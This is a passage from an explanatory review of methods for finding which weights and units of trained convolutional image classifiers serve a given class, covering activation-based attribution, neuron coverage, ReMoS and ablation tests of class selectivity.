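# Locating task-relevant weights in trained convolutional networks: accuracy-driven search and activation-based attribution

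## Weights, neurons and what it means to be responsible for a task

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "stop sign". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, the *weights*, are learned from labelled pictures. A single network usually shares one set of weights among all its classes, and nothing in the trained model marks which weights serve which class. Locating task-relevant weights means finding out, after training, which weights the network depends on for one part of its ability, such as recognising cats.

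Some researchers want to locate task-relevant weights for practical reasons. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, describe a developer who builds a fire alarm on an image-labelling service with around 20,000 classes but needs only two, "fire" and "non-fire". The surplus weights take up memory and computing time, and reusing the whole model also brings along its weaknesses, such as errors when someone makes tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. Pan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, starts from a failure in Google's photo app, which labelled a Black woman a gorilla. Google suppressed the label but left the underlying fault in the model. If engineers had a separate part for each class, they could replace the faulty one with a working one from another model. Other researchers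 mainly want to understand what training produces. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, asked whether networks have separate parts for separate functions, and whether they reuse the same part when the same function is needed again.

Most of the methods belong to one of two families. Activation-based attribution scores the parts of a network by how they respond to the task's inputs. Accuracy-driven search tests subsets of the weights and keeps those that still perform the task. The two can give different results for the same network without either being wrong, because "responsible for a task" has several meanings.

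### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a block of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, giving a 32 × 32 × 3 block. A convolutional layer holds a set of *filters*, each a small block of weights, for instance 5 × 5 × 3. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number under it, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. It then moves the filter to the next position and repeats the calculation. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which on a first layer might be an edge at a certain angle or a blotch of colour. The sums from one filter form a two-dimensional grid, the filter's output *channel*.

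The network then applies the ReLU, the fixed function max(0, x), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting value for a given picture is an *activation*. A pooling step may then shrink each channel, typically by keeping the largest of every four neighbouring values. Later convolutional layers work the same way, except that their filters slide over the previous layer's stack of channels and extend through its full depth. At the end, a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of all the remaining values for each class, called the *class score*. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the scores as the evidence for each class, and a last fixed step turns them into probabilities.

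*Convolutional Neural Networks*, from the notes for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, describes a minimal CIFAR-10 network with 12 filters, one ReLU layer, one pooling layer and one fully connected layer. If the filters are 5 × 5 × 3, the network has 900 weights in the filters and 30,720 in the fully connected layer.

### One filter, thousands of neurons

Filters need so few weights because every position in the picture uses the same ones. CS231n gives the example of the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. Its first layer slides 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 over a picture of 227 × 227 pixels, four pixels at a time, so each filter fits (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 times in each direction. That gives 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 output values. If each value had its own 363 weights and a bias, the layer would need 105,705,600 learned numbers. Since all 3,025 values in a channel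 use one filter, it needs 34,848 weights and 96 biases. Course notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, give the general count as k(f²c + 1) for k filters of size f × f on an input with c channels, whatever the size of the picture.

Weight sharing makes it harder to work out which weights matter from knowing which neurons matter. In a fully connected layer, each weight joins one input to one output, so the weights that feed an important output neuron are easy to identify, and deleting them doesn't affect its neighbours. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes this relation between weights and neurons as many-to-one, and the relation in a convolutional layer as many-to-many. Suppose that in the 2012 network the value at row 10, column 20 of some channel is high whenever the picture shows a cat.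 The 363 weights that produce this value also produce the other 3,024 values of that channel, so deleting them wipes out the whole channel. Deleting outgoing weights instead has the same problem, because the filters of the next convolutional layer also apply the same weights to the channel at every position.

Pan ran into this obstacle when extending an earlier method from fully connected layers to convolutional ones. Pan left the filters whole and kept a list of output positions that the task does not use. This works for building a smaller classifier, but the list identifies only output positions, and the weights that produce those outputs remain as mixed as before.

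Scoring whole channels avoids the problem, since each channel has exactly one filter. This is coarser, and Csordás and colleagues argue that it can mislead. They compare units to "wires" that transmit information while the weights compute. Two functions may send their results through the same unit and still use different weights to compute them.

Papers disagree about what a neuron is. CS231n defines it as a single output value, one of the 290,400. *Feature Visualization* also distinguishes a neuron, which sits at one position, from the channel it belongs to. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a whole channel in convolutional networks. It reports that memorisation of an unusual training example often depends on around five neurons, but those five may contain thousands of single output values. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the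 Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls weight-level neurons, each of which is one weight. It points out that zeroing one of these cuts a single connection, which is different from switching off a unit.

The least confusing convention is to use a separate word for each thing. A *weight* is one learned number, a *filter* is the block of weights that slides across the input, a *unit* is the whole output channel that a filter produces, and a *neuron* is one value in a layer's output.

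Picking the largest weights, without considering neurons, is an unreliable way to find the important ones. Chen and colleagues zeroed weights one at a time in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of a larger photograph collection. They ranked the weights by the resulting loss of accuracy and compared that ranking with a ranking by size. The top tenths of the two lists shared at most about 25% of their members, where unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Perturbing the largest tenth cut accuracy by 45–80% under some operations, against 3–7% for random perturbations, yet about a third of those weights had minimal impact. When they removed the largest tenth and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its starting level, and they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. They treat the three measurements as separate proxies for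 importance and decline to merge them. This seems right, because disturbing a weight can greatly reduce accuracy even if retraining can easily replace it.

### Sufficient, necessary, exclusive

Any claim about responsibility needs a *target task*, the part of the network's ability under study. This is usually one class or a group of classes, together with test pictures and a measure of success. The researcher then removes weights or units, usually by setting them to zero, and measures what changes. This removal is called an *ablation*. A *mask* is a list with a 1 for each weight or unit to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. Applying the mask leaves a *subnetwork*, and the share of the original weights that it keeps is the *retention rate*. Even with one mask entry per filter instead of one per weight, Qi and colleagues count 2⁴²²⁴ possible masks for each class in VGG-16, a common network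 with 4,224 filters.

A subnetwork used to distinguish "fire" from "not fire" still has the original network's classes as its outputs. Some methods therefore attach a *head*, a small output layer trained for the target task. SeaM, the search tool that Qi and colleagues built for cases like the fire alarm, does this. Because the head is newly trained, it may account for some of the subnetwork's success.

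A set of weights can be "responsible" for a task in three senses. It is *sufficient* if it can perform the target task with all other weights removed. It is *necessary* if removing it from the full network makes the network fail at the task. It is *exclusive* if removing it harms performance on the target task but not on other tasks.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, a study of language models, explain how a set can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If two parts of a network can each do the whole job, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. A part that carries out one indispensable step is necessary but cannot do the job alone. An early edge filter might be necessary in this way for the class "cat", since the network cannot recognise cats without it but the filter cannot recognise them by itself. It would probably not be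 exclusive to that class, because dogs and ships have edges too. Chang and Bergen also note that the full network is trivially sufficient and necessary for everything it does, so knowing that a set has either property is not very informative unless one also checks whether the set contains anything superfluous.

The relevant meaning depends on the purpose. The fire-alarm developer needs a sufficient set, preferably a small one, and can ignore duplicates elsewhere in the network. Someone who wants to remove a faulty class from a classifier needs an exclusive set, because removing a merely sufficient one may leave a duplicate of the fault in place or damage classes that work correctly.

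Csordás and colleagues test whether weights are exclusive to a task by training a mask that keeps the weights the task uses, then swapping the mask's zeros and ones and running the network on the remaining weights. If the kept weights were exclusive, the remaining network should fail on the target task and do well on the complementary one. They tested a small fully connected network trained to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100. The mask for the first pair kept 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the other. The inverted mask gave 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second, so the two sums used largely separate weights even though the operation was the same. They caution that the method is limited to entirely disjoint weights. Where two tasks overlap, inverting the mask of one removes shared weights that the other needs.

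### Four units, two classes

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far the meanings can diverge. Suppose its last hidden layer has four units, h1 to h4, each reduced to a single number. It computes

d = 0.1·h1 + 2·h2 + 2·h3 + 0·h4 − 1

and outputs "A" if d is above zero and "B" otherwise. On a picture of class A the activations (h1, h2, h3, h4) are (5, 1, 1, 3), which gives d = 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3.5. On a picture of class B they are (5, 0, 0, 0), which gives d = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both answers are correct. The target task is to tell the two pictures apart. Each unit has only one outgoing weight here, so zeroing the unit and zeroing that weight have the same effect on d.

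| Unit | Activation on A | Activation on B | Outgoing weight | d on A and B without this unit | d on A and B with this unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 and −1.0 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 and −1.0 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 and −1.0 |
| h4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 and −0.5 | −1.0 and −1.0 |

Ranking the units by their raw activation on A puts h1 first, then h4, with h2 and h3 last. But h1 has the value 5 on both pictures and adds 0.5 to d each time, so it doesn't help tell them apart. *Class selectivity*, which measures how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the rest, correctly excludes h1 but selects h4 along with h2 and h3. Ranked by plain difference in activation, h4 even comes first, with 3 on A and 0 on the other picture, yet its outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on the answer. Multiplying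 each difference in activation by the outgoing weight gives the right result here (0, 2, 2 and 0), but a unit deep inside a real network affects the answer through many later layers, and no single weight sums up its effect.

Removing units one at a time works no better. Whichever unit is removed, d stays above zero on A and below zero on B, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that no unit matters. Removing both h2 and h3 lowers d on A to −0.5, and the network then outputs "B" for every input. The pair is therefore necessary, although neither unit is necessary on its own. Chang and Bergen's stricter notion of completeness covers this case. A complete set includes every weight that affects the task under at least one ablation of the rest, which here means h2 and h3. Nobody can check every ablation in a network of realistic size, so they test necessity and sufficiency instead.

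The last column of the table shows that h2 alone is sufficient, since d is 1 on A and −1 on B, and the same holds for h3 alone. These are the two smallest sufficient sets, equal in size and accuracy. A search that starts from all four units and deletes each one it can while the rest remain sufficient ends with h3 if it tries deleting h2 before h3, and with h2 if it tries them in the opposite order. Both results are correct, but they have no units in common. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated nervous systems built on biological wiring diagrams, reports that sufficient circuits are generally not unique, and rejects overlap with a single reference circuit as a measure of success.

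The vocabulary of published work can hide this. Csordás and colleagues call the module their mask uncovers "necessary" for the target function, but their training rewards task performance and penalises the weights it keeps, which favours a small sufficient set. On the four-unit network, such a mask could keep h2 alone. The inverted mask would then keep h1, h3 and h4, giving d = 1.5 on A and −0.5 on B, and the remaining network would still classify both pictures correctly. Their own inversion test would therefore show that h2 is not necessary.

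Exclusivity is harder to judge with two classes. Removing h2 and h3 makes the network fail on A but not on B. This doesn't show that the pair is exclusive to A, because the network outputs B when the units add nothing to the −1 in d, and it would still get B right with all four units removed. A proper test needs more classes. If the score of a third class C also depended on h2, removing the pair would harm C too, so the pair would be necessary for A but not exclusive to it.

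Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of "smallest" and illustrate them with a circuit of six components. The circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of the components equal 1, and this output always equals the input bit x2. The component v1 equals x2, while v2 and v3 both equal the other input bit, x1. The set {v1, v2, v3} works, and removing any single member breaks it. But v2 and v3 cancel, so removing both together leaves v1, which works alone. A search that deletes one component at a time can therefore get stuck at three components when one is enough. This cannot happen in the four-unit network, because adding a unit to a working subset never stops it from working. Hadad and colleagues call that property monotonicity and prove that, where it holds, a smallest sufficient set is a smallest set that shares at least one member with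 every set whose removal breaks the task. In this network, every such breaking set contains both h2 and h3, so either unit alone is sufficient. Conversely, a smallest breaking set must include a member of every sufficient set, and since {h2} and {h3} are both sufficient, it must include both units.

All of these results assume that removing a unit means setting it to zero. This is common practice, but critics call it arbitrary because the unit may never have been zero during training. A usual alternative is to substitute the unit's average activation. h2 averages 0.5 over the two pictures, and substituting that value changes d on B to 0.5 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, so the network wrongly outputs "A". With averages, h2 and h3 each become necessary, and together they form the only smallest sufficient set.

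The choice of replacement value also matters in real classifiers. Hadad and colleagues searched for small sufficient sets of filters in a CIFAR-10 network, replacing the removed activations with zeros in one search and with averages in another. They then let the removed activations take any value that slightly altered pictures could produce. Under this test, only 46.4% of the subnetworks found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with averages kept their class scores within the permitted distance of the full network's.

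## Locating weights by recording activations

A computer calculates the value of every neuron in the network whenever it classifies a picture, so recording those values takes almost no extra computation. One pass through a labelled collection of pictures shows how each neuron responds to every class. Testing filters by removing them is much slower, because a researcher who removes the filters of VGG-16 one at a time has to run the whole collection 4,224 times.

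Activation-based attribution records neuron activations, which takes little compute, and assumes that the neurons that respond to a class are the ones the network uses to recognize it. It scores neurons by their responses, then uses those scores to decide which weights are relevant. Published methods differ in what they count as a response and in how they get from neuron scores to weights.

### One module per class

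In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) wanted to split a trained classifier into modules, one per class, so that developers could reuse or replace one class without retraining. They trained 16 small fully connected networks on four datasets of small images: handwritten digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothes, each with ten classes. Each network had one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons.

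To build the module for the digit 0, Pan and Rajan copy the network and run up to 1,000 training pictures of zeros through the original. For each picture, they check every hidden neuron's value just before the ReLU. A neuron at or below zero passes nothing on, so in the copy they zero its bias, the weights leading into it and, in most layers, the weights leading out of it. Zeroed weights stay at zero for later pictures, so the remaining weights are roughly those whose neurons fire on every picture in the sample. This rule could leave almost nothing, so they stop removing weights once only 10% of those feeding the output layer are still non-zero.

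The stripped copy classifies every picture as "0" because it no longer has the weights needed to recognise other digits. Pan and Rajan therefore also ran pictures of the other nine digits and restored the original weights leading into any neuron that had a positive value on them. They tried four ways of adding these negative examples, and the choice greatly affected the results.

The most successful version processes the zeros first and then an equal number of other digits. In the output layer, it restores weights for a class only if the network gives that class a probability above 50%. Modules built this way lost an average of 0.29 percentage points of accuracy. Another version processes the zeros last, which undoes much of what the other digits had restored. Its average accuracy was 22.93%, and seven of the 16 networks scored about 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes.

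The reversed order also produced the modules with the least in common. Pan and Rajan measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for modules that share nothing and 1 for identical modules. The index was 0.14 or lower in 14 of the 16 networks, compared with 0.43 to 0.78 for the successful version. The reversed order gave good accuracy only in the other two networks (96.27% and 83.84%), where the modules overlapped by about half.

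Finally, the procedure merges the nine unwanted outputs into a single "not 0" output, whose incoming weights are the average of the nine originals, and merges hidden neurons that feed only the unwanted classes. All ten modules run side by side to classify a new picture. If exactly one module accepts the picture, that module's class is the answer. If several or none accept it, the answer is the class of the module that gives its own class the highest probability.

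After these steps, the voting modules were on average 0.01 points less accurate than the original networks. Two of the digit networks lost 1.57 and 2.14 points, one letter network gained 3.45, and the other thirteen changed by less than 0.2. In the nine networks whose accuracy stayed the same or improved, an average of 33.79% of a module's weights were zero, so a module kept about two thirds of the network's weights to recognise one of ten classes.

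Pan and Rajan also tested modules in pairs, comparing each pair with a new network trained on just those two classes. Average accuracy was about the same, but the modules for "shirt" and "T-shirt" distinguished the two with only 52.4% accuracy, close to chance, compared with 84.7% for a new network. Accuracy was also lower than a new network's when they mixed modules from different collections. Ten digit modules combined with the modules for the letters A and B reached 83.40%, compared with 91.45% for a network trained on all twelve classes. The only negative examples for a digit module were other digits, which probably explains part of the gap.

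### Convolutional layers: positions in place of weights

Pan's extension to convolutional networks lists unused output positions instead of deleting weights, and it also changes which neurons count as silent. It lists a position only if its value is zero or negative for every picture of the class. It therefore keeps every neuron that fires on any of the pictures, whereas the earlier method kept roughly those that fire on all of them.

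The procedure uses about as many negative examples as positive ones. For a network with 200 classes, it runs 1,000 pictures of the target class and five from each of the other 199. The negative examples can only shorten the list of positions left out of the module, because the procedure restores every position they activate.

Pan then tries to lengthen the list by working backwards from the output. The procedure adds a hidden neuron in the fully connected part if its only strong weights are towards the unwanted classes. Continuing through a convolutional layer is harder because the filter's windows overlap, so one input position feeds several output positions. The procedure can add an input position only when all of those outputs are already on the list. This last step raised the average Jaccard index between a module and the full network only from 0.63 to 0.64.

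The experiments used three sizes of ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Pan preferred the version that works backwards only to the last convolutional layer. The results for that version are below.

| Network and data | Accuracy of full network | Accuracy of voting modules | Jaccard index, module and full network |
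|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 44.5% | 41.2% | 0.52 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 44.9% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-20, ImageNet-200 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet-200 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 0.72 |
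| ResNet-56, ImageNet-200 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 0.71 |

The average loss is 1.77 points, which Pan describes as small. The last two columns show that the three networks whose modules differ most from the original also lost the most accuracy. ResNet-32 on ImageNet-200 shows a similar pattern across two versions of the method. Its modules had an index of 0.33 and an accuracy of 21.0% without the backward step, and 0.72 and 31.5% with it. If the recordings had reliably identified irrelevant positions, removing more of them should have had little effect on accuracy.

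As in the earlier study, modules combined better within a dataset than across datasets. Pairs of modules from the same dataset beat newly trained two-class networks by 2.5 points on average, while pairs that mixed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did 12.06 points worse than such networks. Repeating the negative-example step with images of the partner class reduced that gap to 7.63 points.

### Average response per class

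Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, scored whole units instead of single positions in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each unit's absolute activation over the pictures of each class. In early layers the averages were similar across classes, which fits the idea that these layers detect edges and colours useful for recognising every class. In later layers the averages differed sharply, and most units responded mainly to one class. Yu and colleagues call the chain of units most important to a class its "critical path".

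They argue that a larger activation means a larger contribution to the class score whenever the next layer's weight is non-zero. Unit h1 in the four-unit network from the previous section is a counterexample, since it has a large activation and a non-zero weight in the next layer but doesn't help tell the two pictures apart.

For the final selection, Yu and colleagues ranked units by their average activation multiplied by a gradient, which measures how strongly the class score reacts to a small change in the unit. For each class, they kept the top 10% of units in each of the last six convolutional layers, or 52 of 512. They left the earlier layers whole, set the biases of the class scores to zero and did no retraining. The network shrank from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes. On average, it recognised 98.6% of the pictures of its class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others.

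Because the reduced network wrongly accepts 11.0% of pictures from other classes, about half of its positive answers would be wrong on a test set spread evenly over ten classes. Of 10,000 such pictures, it would accept about 986 of the 1,000 in the target class and 990 of the 9,000 others. The reduction is still far larger than Pan's. However, Yu and colleagues give removal results only for the score that combines activation and gradient, and the gradient carries information about later layers that a recording lacks, so the results don't show how well recorded activations would work alone. They did find that activation and gradient identify similar groups of units for cats and dogs in the one layer they display.

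### Counting how often neurons fire

Another way to summarise recordings is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that a set of test pictures activates above some threshold t. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers measure what share of a program's lines their tests execute. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, illustrate neuron coverage with a network of six neurons, after scaling each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1. Four neurons have scaled outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, so the coverage is 4/6 = 0.67 at t = 0 and 1/6 = 0.17 at t = 0.75.

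Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, turned this idea into a score for individual weights. They studied transfer learning, in which a developer downloads a public "teacher" network and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a small set of pictures to produce a "student". The student often inherits the teacher's defects, such as a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker planted to trigger wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the weights that matter to the student's task and wipe the others before fine-tuning.

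ReMoS begins by running the student's pictures through the teacher and counting, for each neuron, how many pictures push it above a threshold. The coverage of a weight is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it joins. ReMoS then ranks all weights from lowest to highest coverage, ranks them again from smallest to largest absolute value, and computes

score = (rank by coverage) − (rank by size).

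The method uses ranks because the raw sizes and coverage counts are not comparable. In one network, the sizes ran from 10⁻¹² to 1.02 and the counts from 0 to 5,374. The method keeps the values of weights above a cut-off, sets the rest to zero, and then fine-tunes the whole network. The recording takes a few minutes, and scoring and selecting the weights takes about three more on ResNet50, the larger of the two image networks.

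Because the score subtracts a weight's size rank from its coverage rank, a small weight can outscore a large one with higher coverage. Suppose there are ten weights, ranked from lowest to highest on each measure. A weight that ranks 9th for coverage and 10th for size scores −1. One that ranks 5th for coverage and 1st for size scores 4 and is more likely to be kept, although the student's pictures activate its neurons less often. Zhang and colleagues subtract size deliberately, reasoning that large weights hold most of the teacher's knowledge, including its defects. The surviving weights are therefore not simply those with the best evidence of relevance.

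Zhang and colleagues give the formula for fully connected layers and report that the method also works for other designs. It distinguishes between weights somewhat less precisely in convolutional layers. If coverage is counted once per unit, all nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter that link the same two units get the same coverage, so the method can distinguish them only by their magnitude.

ReMoS removed defects well. On five image datasets, its students kept about 98% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. They inherited roughly a quarter as many errors under one kind of adversarial attack (tiny, deliberate changes to an image) and about a seventh as many from backdoors. The experiment is weaker evidence that coverage locates the right weights. The surviving weights clearly held something useful, since students trained entirely from scratch reached only 58% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.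 But Zhang and colleagues write that these weights make up a large portion of the teacher, and fine-tuning could repair wrong deletions. Their six comparison methods do not include a random selection of the same number of weights, which would have shown how much the coverage counts contribute.

### Doubts about coverage

Before ReMoS, researchers had questioned neuron coverage as a measure of how well a set of pictures tests a network. Earlier studies had reported that test sets with high coverage reveal more faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, concluded that those studies had probably found faults because they were searching for adversarial pictures, and that high coverage had little to do with it. Fine-grained coverage criteria divide the possible activations into many small regions, and the aim is to reach as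 many as possible. In a preliminary exploration, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural pictures filled it only sparsely.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that raises coverage by spreading activation more evenly within a layer. They produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of successful attacks. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both positive and strong, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images (44 of 64 correlations were negative). They stress that these are correlations and do not consider coverage useless, but they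 warn against making it the goal when generating tests.

Neither study removed any weights or tried to locate a class, so neither refutes ReMoS. Coverage could be a poor target for test generation and still rank weights tolerably well. Some of the findings still apply to ReMoS, however. Before any attack, average coverage across the eight networks was 85.61% at a threshold of 0, 22.79% at 0.2 and 1.20% at 0.75. Whether a neuron counts as responding therefore depends heavily on the threshold the researcher picks, and ReMoS needs one too. Harel-Canada and colleagues also noticed that some classes have higher coverage than others to begin with, so the same threshold may mark very different numbers of neurons for different classes.

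*NPC* (2022) raises the objection most relevant to localisation. It points out that nobody knows how the existing coverage criteria relate to the network's decision logic, for example whether activating one more neuron triggers any new behaviour. It proposes a different coverage measure based on paths through the network.

The debate over coverage measures continues. In an empirical study, Yan and colleagues (2020) took a more favourable view. They identified practical situations for using the measures and found that different kinds of coverage complement each other. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review for a 2026 software engineering conference, argues that Neural Coverage, a newer criterion from 2023, can change in value with the order of the test images and does not always respond to added tests as a coverage measure should.

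### Responding to a class and contributing to the answer

Recording a neuron's activations can show that its value carries information about a class, but not that later layers use this information. In the four-unit network, h4's outgoing weight is zero, and no amount of recording at h4 would reveal this, because the weight is applied after h4's activation is computed.

Recorded activations don't show whether the rest of the network uses a neuron, but for some purposes this doesn't matter. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) presents a tool that displays activations so that people can examine how well a network's layers separate the classes. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) uses single neurons to classify images, with the aim of finding concepts outside the vocabulary that the model learned. Its NeuronClassifier labels every neuron in an image network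 with a concept, then finds, say, a rug by picking whichever of several pictures most activates the "rug" neuron. This works even if the rest of the network doesn't use that neuron, because the researcher reads its activation directly. Someone who wants to delete or extract weights does need to know whether the network uses a neuron, because deleting an unused one won't change the network's output.

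Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use terms from neuroscience to distinguish what a neuron responds to (its receptive field) from its effect on the output (its projective field). An activation reflects only the receptive field. They estimate a neuron's *contribution*, which combines the two, by following gradients from the output back to the neuron. Contributions can be negative even though activations after a ReLU cannot. A unit that is highly active on pictures of a class may therefore lower the score for that class, but a ranking by activation would place it among the units that raise the score most.

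They compared contributions with activations in ResNet-50, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were, so many units that respond to an image have little influence on the network's output. They then grouped units that tend to act together, once using contributions and once using activations, and matched the groups to classes. For each class, they either removed the leading units of the best-matching group or kept only those units. Across the 1,000 classes, contribution-based groups identified necessary and sufficient units more reliably, and fewer removals were needed to eliminate performance on the target class. Activation-based groups also helped locate these units, but less efficiently.

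Any method that scores neurons one by one faces a further difficulty, because neurons that look specialised in recordings may not be selectively important to a task. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They recorded how much each neuron's activity varied during two unrelated tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks using softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU activation function, 74% of neurons appeared to specialise in one task. Removing the neurons assigned to a task harmed that task and largely spared the other. In networks using tanh, the recordings still marked 30% of neurons as specialised, but removing them caused so much damage elsewhere that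 the index of selective harm was 0.00.

The tanh networks separated the two tasks by combinations of neurons, or directions in the space of all activations, rather than by individual neurons. When Saha and colleagues removed directions instead of single neurons, the index rose to 0.37 for perpendicular directions and 0.47 for more general ones. They found something similar in image networks, where the content of a picture and its artistic style occupy separate directions but overlapping sets of neurons. Their experiments do not make clear how far this applies to single classes in a convolutional classifier. Where it does, a list of responding neurons will either be incomplete or include many neurons that other classes need, however carefully the researcher records activations.

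### Deciding how much to remove

Given these uncertainties, someone who trusts the scores only moderately will set the cut-off so that doubtful weights stay. Keeping an unnecessary weight uses some memory but does no visible harm to accuracy, whereas deleting a needed one can ruin the module.

Pan's rule for convolutional layers applies this caution by removing a neuron only if it is silent on all 1,000 target pictures. If the pictures are independent, a neuron that fires on a share p of them is silent on all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For a neuron that fires on one picture in 200, this is about 0.7%, so the procedure almost always keeps it. Adding pictures makes removal even less likely, because each picture is another chance for the neuron to fire. The procedure then uses the negative examples to restore all the neurons that respond to other classes. A module needs some of these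 to reject pictures outside its target class, but the recordings don't show which.

The 2020 rule has the opposite bias, since each new image can only remove more weights. Pan and Rajan had to limit the removal with the 10% floor and the restored weights, and accuracy fell when the restoration failed. ReMoS avoids this problem partly by keeping a large share of the weights and partly by retraining afterwards. Some researchers now avoid splitting trained networks altogether. *NeMo* (2025), which traces its line of work back to Pan and Rajan, encourages modules to form during training.

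Recorded activations also don't determine where the cut-off belongs. They gave Pan, Rajan, and Yu and colleagues an ordering or a rule, but the researchers had to measure task performance to decide how far to follow it. Pan and Rajan compared accuracy and overlap to choose among their four ways of adding negative examples. Pan set the threshold for the backward step by experiment. Yu and colleagues report that keeping less than 10% of the units can make accuracy collapse, which they could only have learned by trying.

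## Testing activation scores by removing units

If ranking units by their activations reflects their importance to a task, removing a unit near the top should harm the task more than removing one near the bottom. Researchers can check this by removing units one at a time, ranking them by the resulting damage and comparing the two rankings. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

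### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ran this check on class selectivity. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all test pictures of each class and, in convolutional layers, over all positions in the channel. They then computed

selectivity = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max),

where μmax is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ−max is the average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on ships and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. It ignores the overall strength of the response, so averages of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.5. It also ignores what later layers do with the unit: h4 in the four-unit network, which has no effect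 on the answer, scores a perfect 1.

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss, a measure of error, rose on test pictures of all classes. On the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

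The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about the class, even if that information is spread across many classes. The results were similar. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, and that trying to understand a network by studying its most selective units may be misleading.

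### One class or all of them

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that the result depends on what one measures. They trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They also removed one unit at a time, but recorded the change in accuracy for each class separately.

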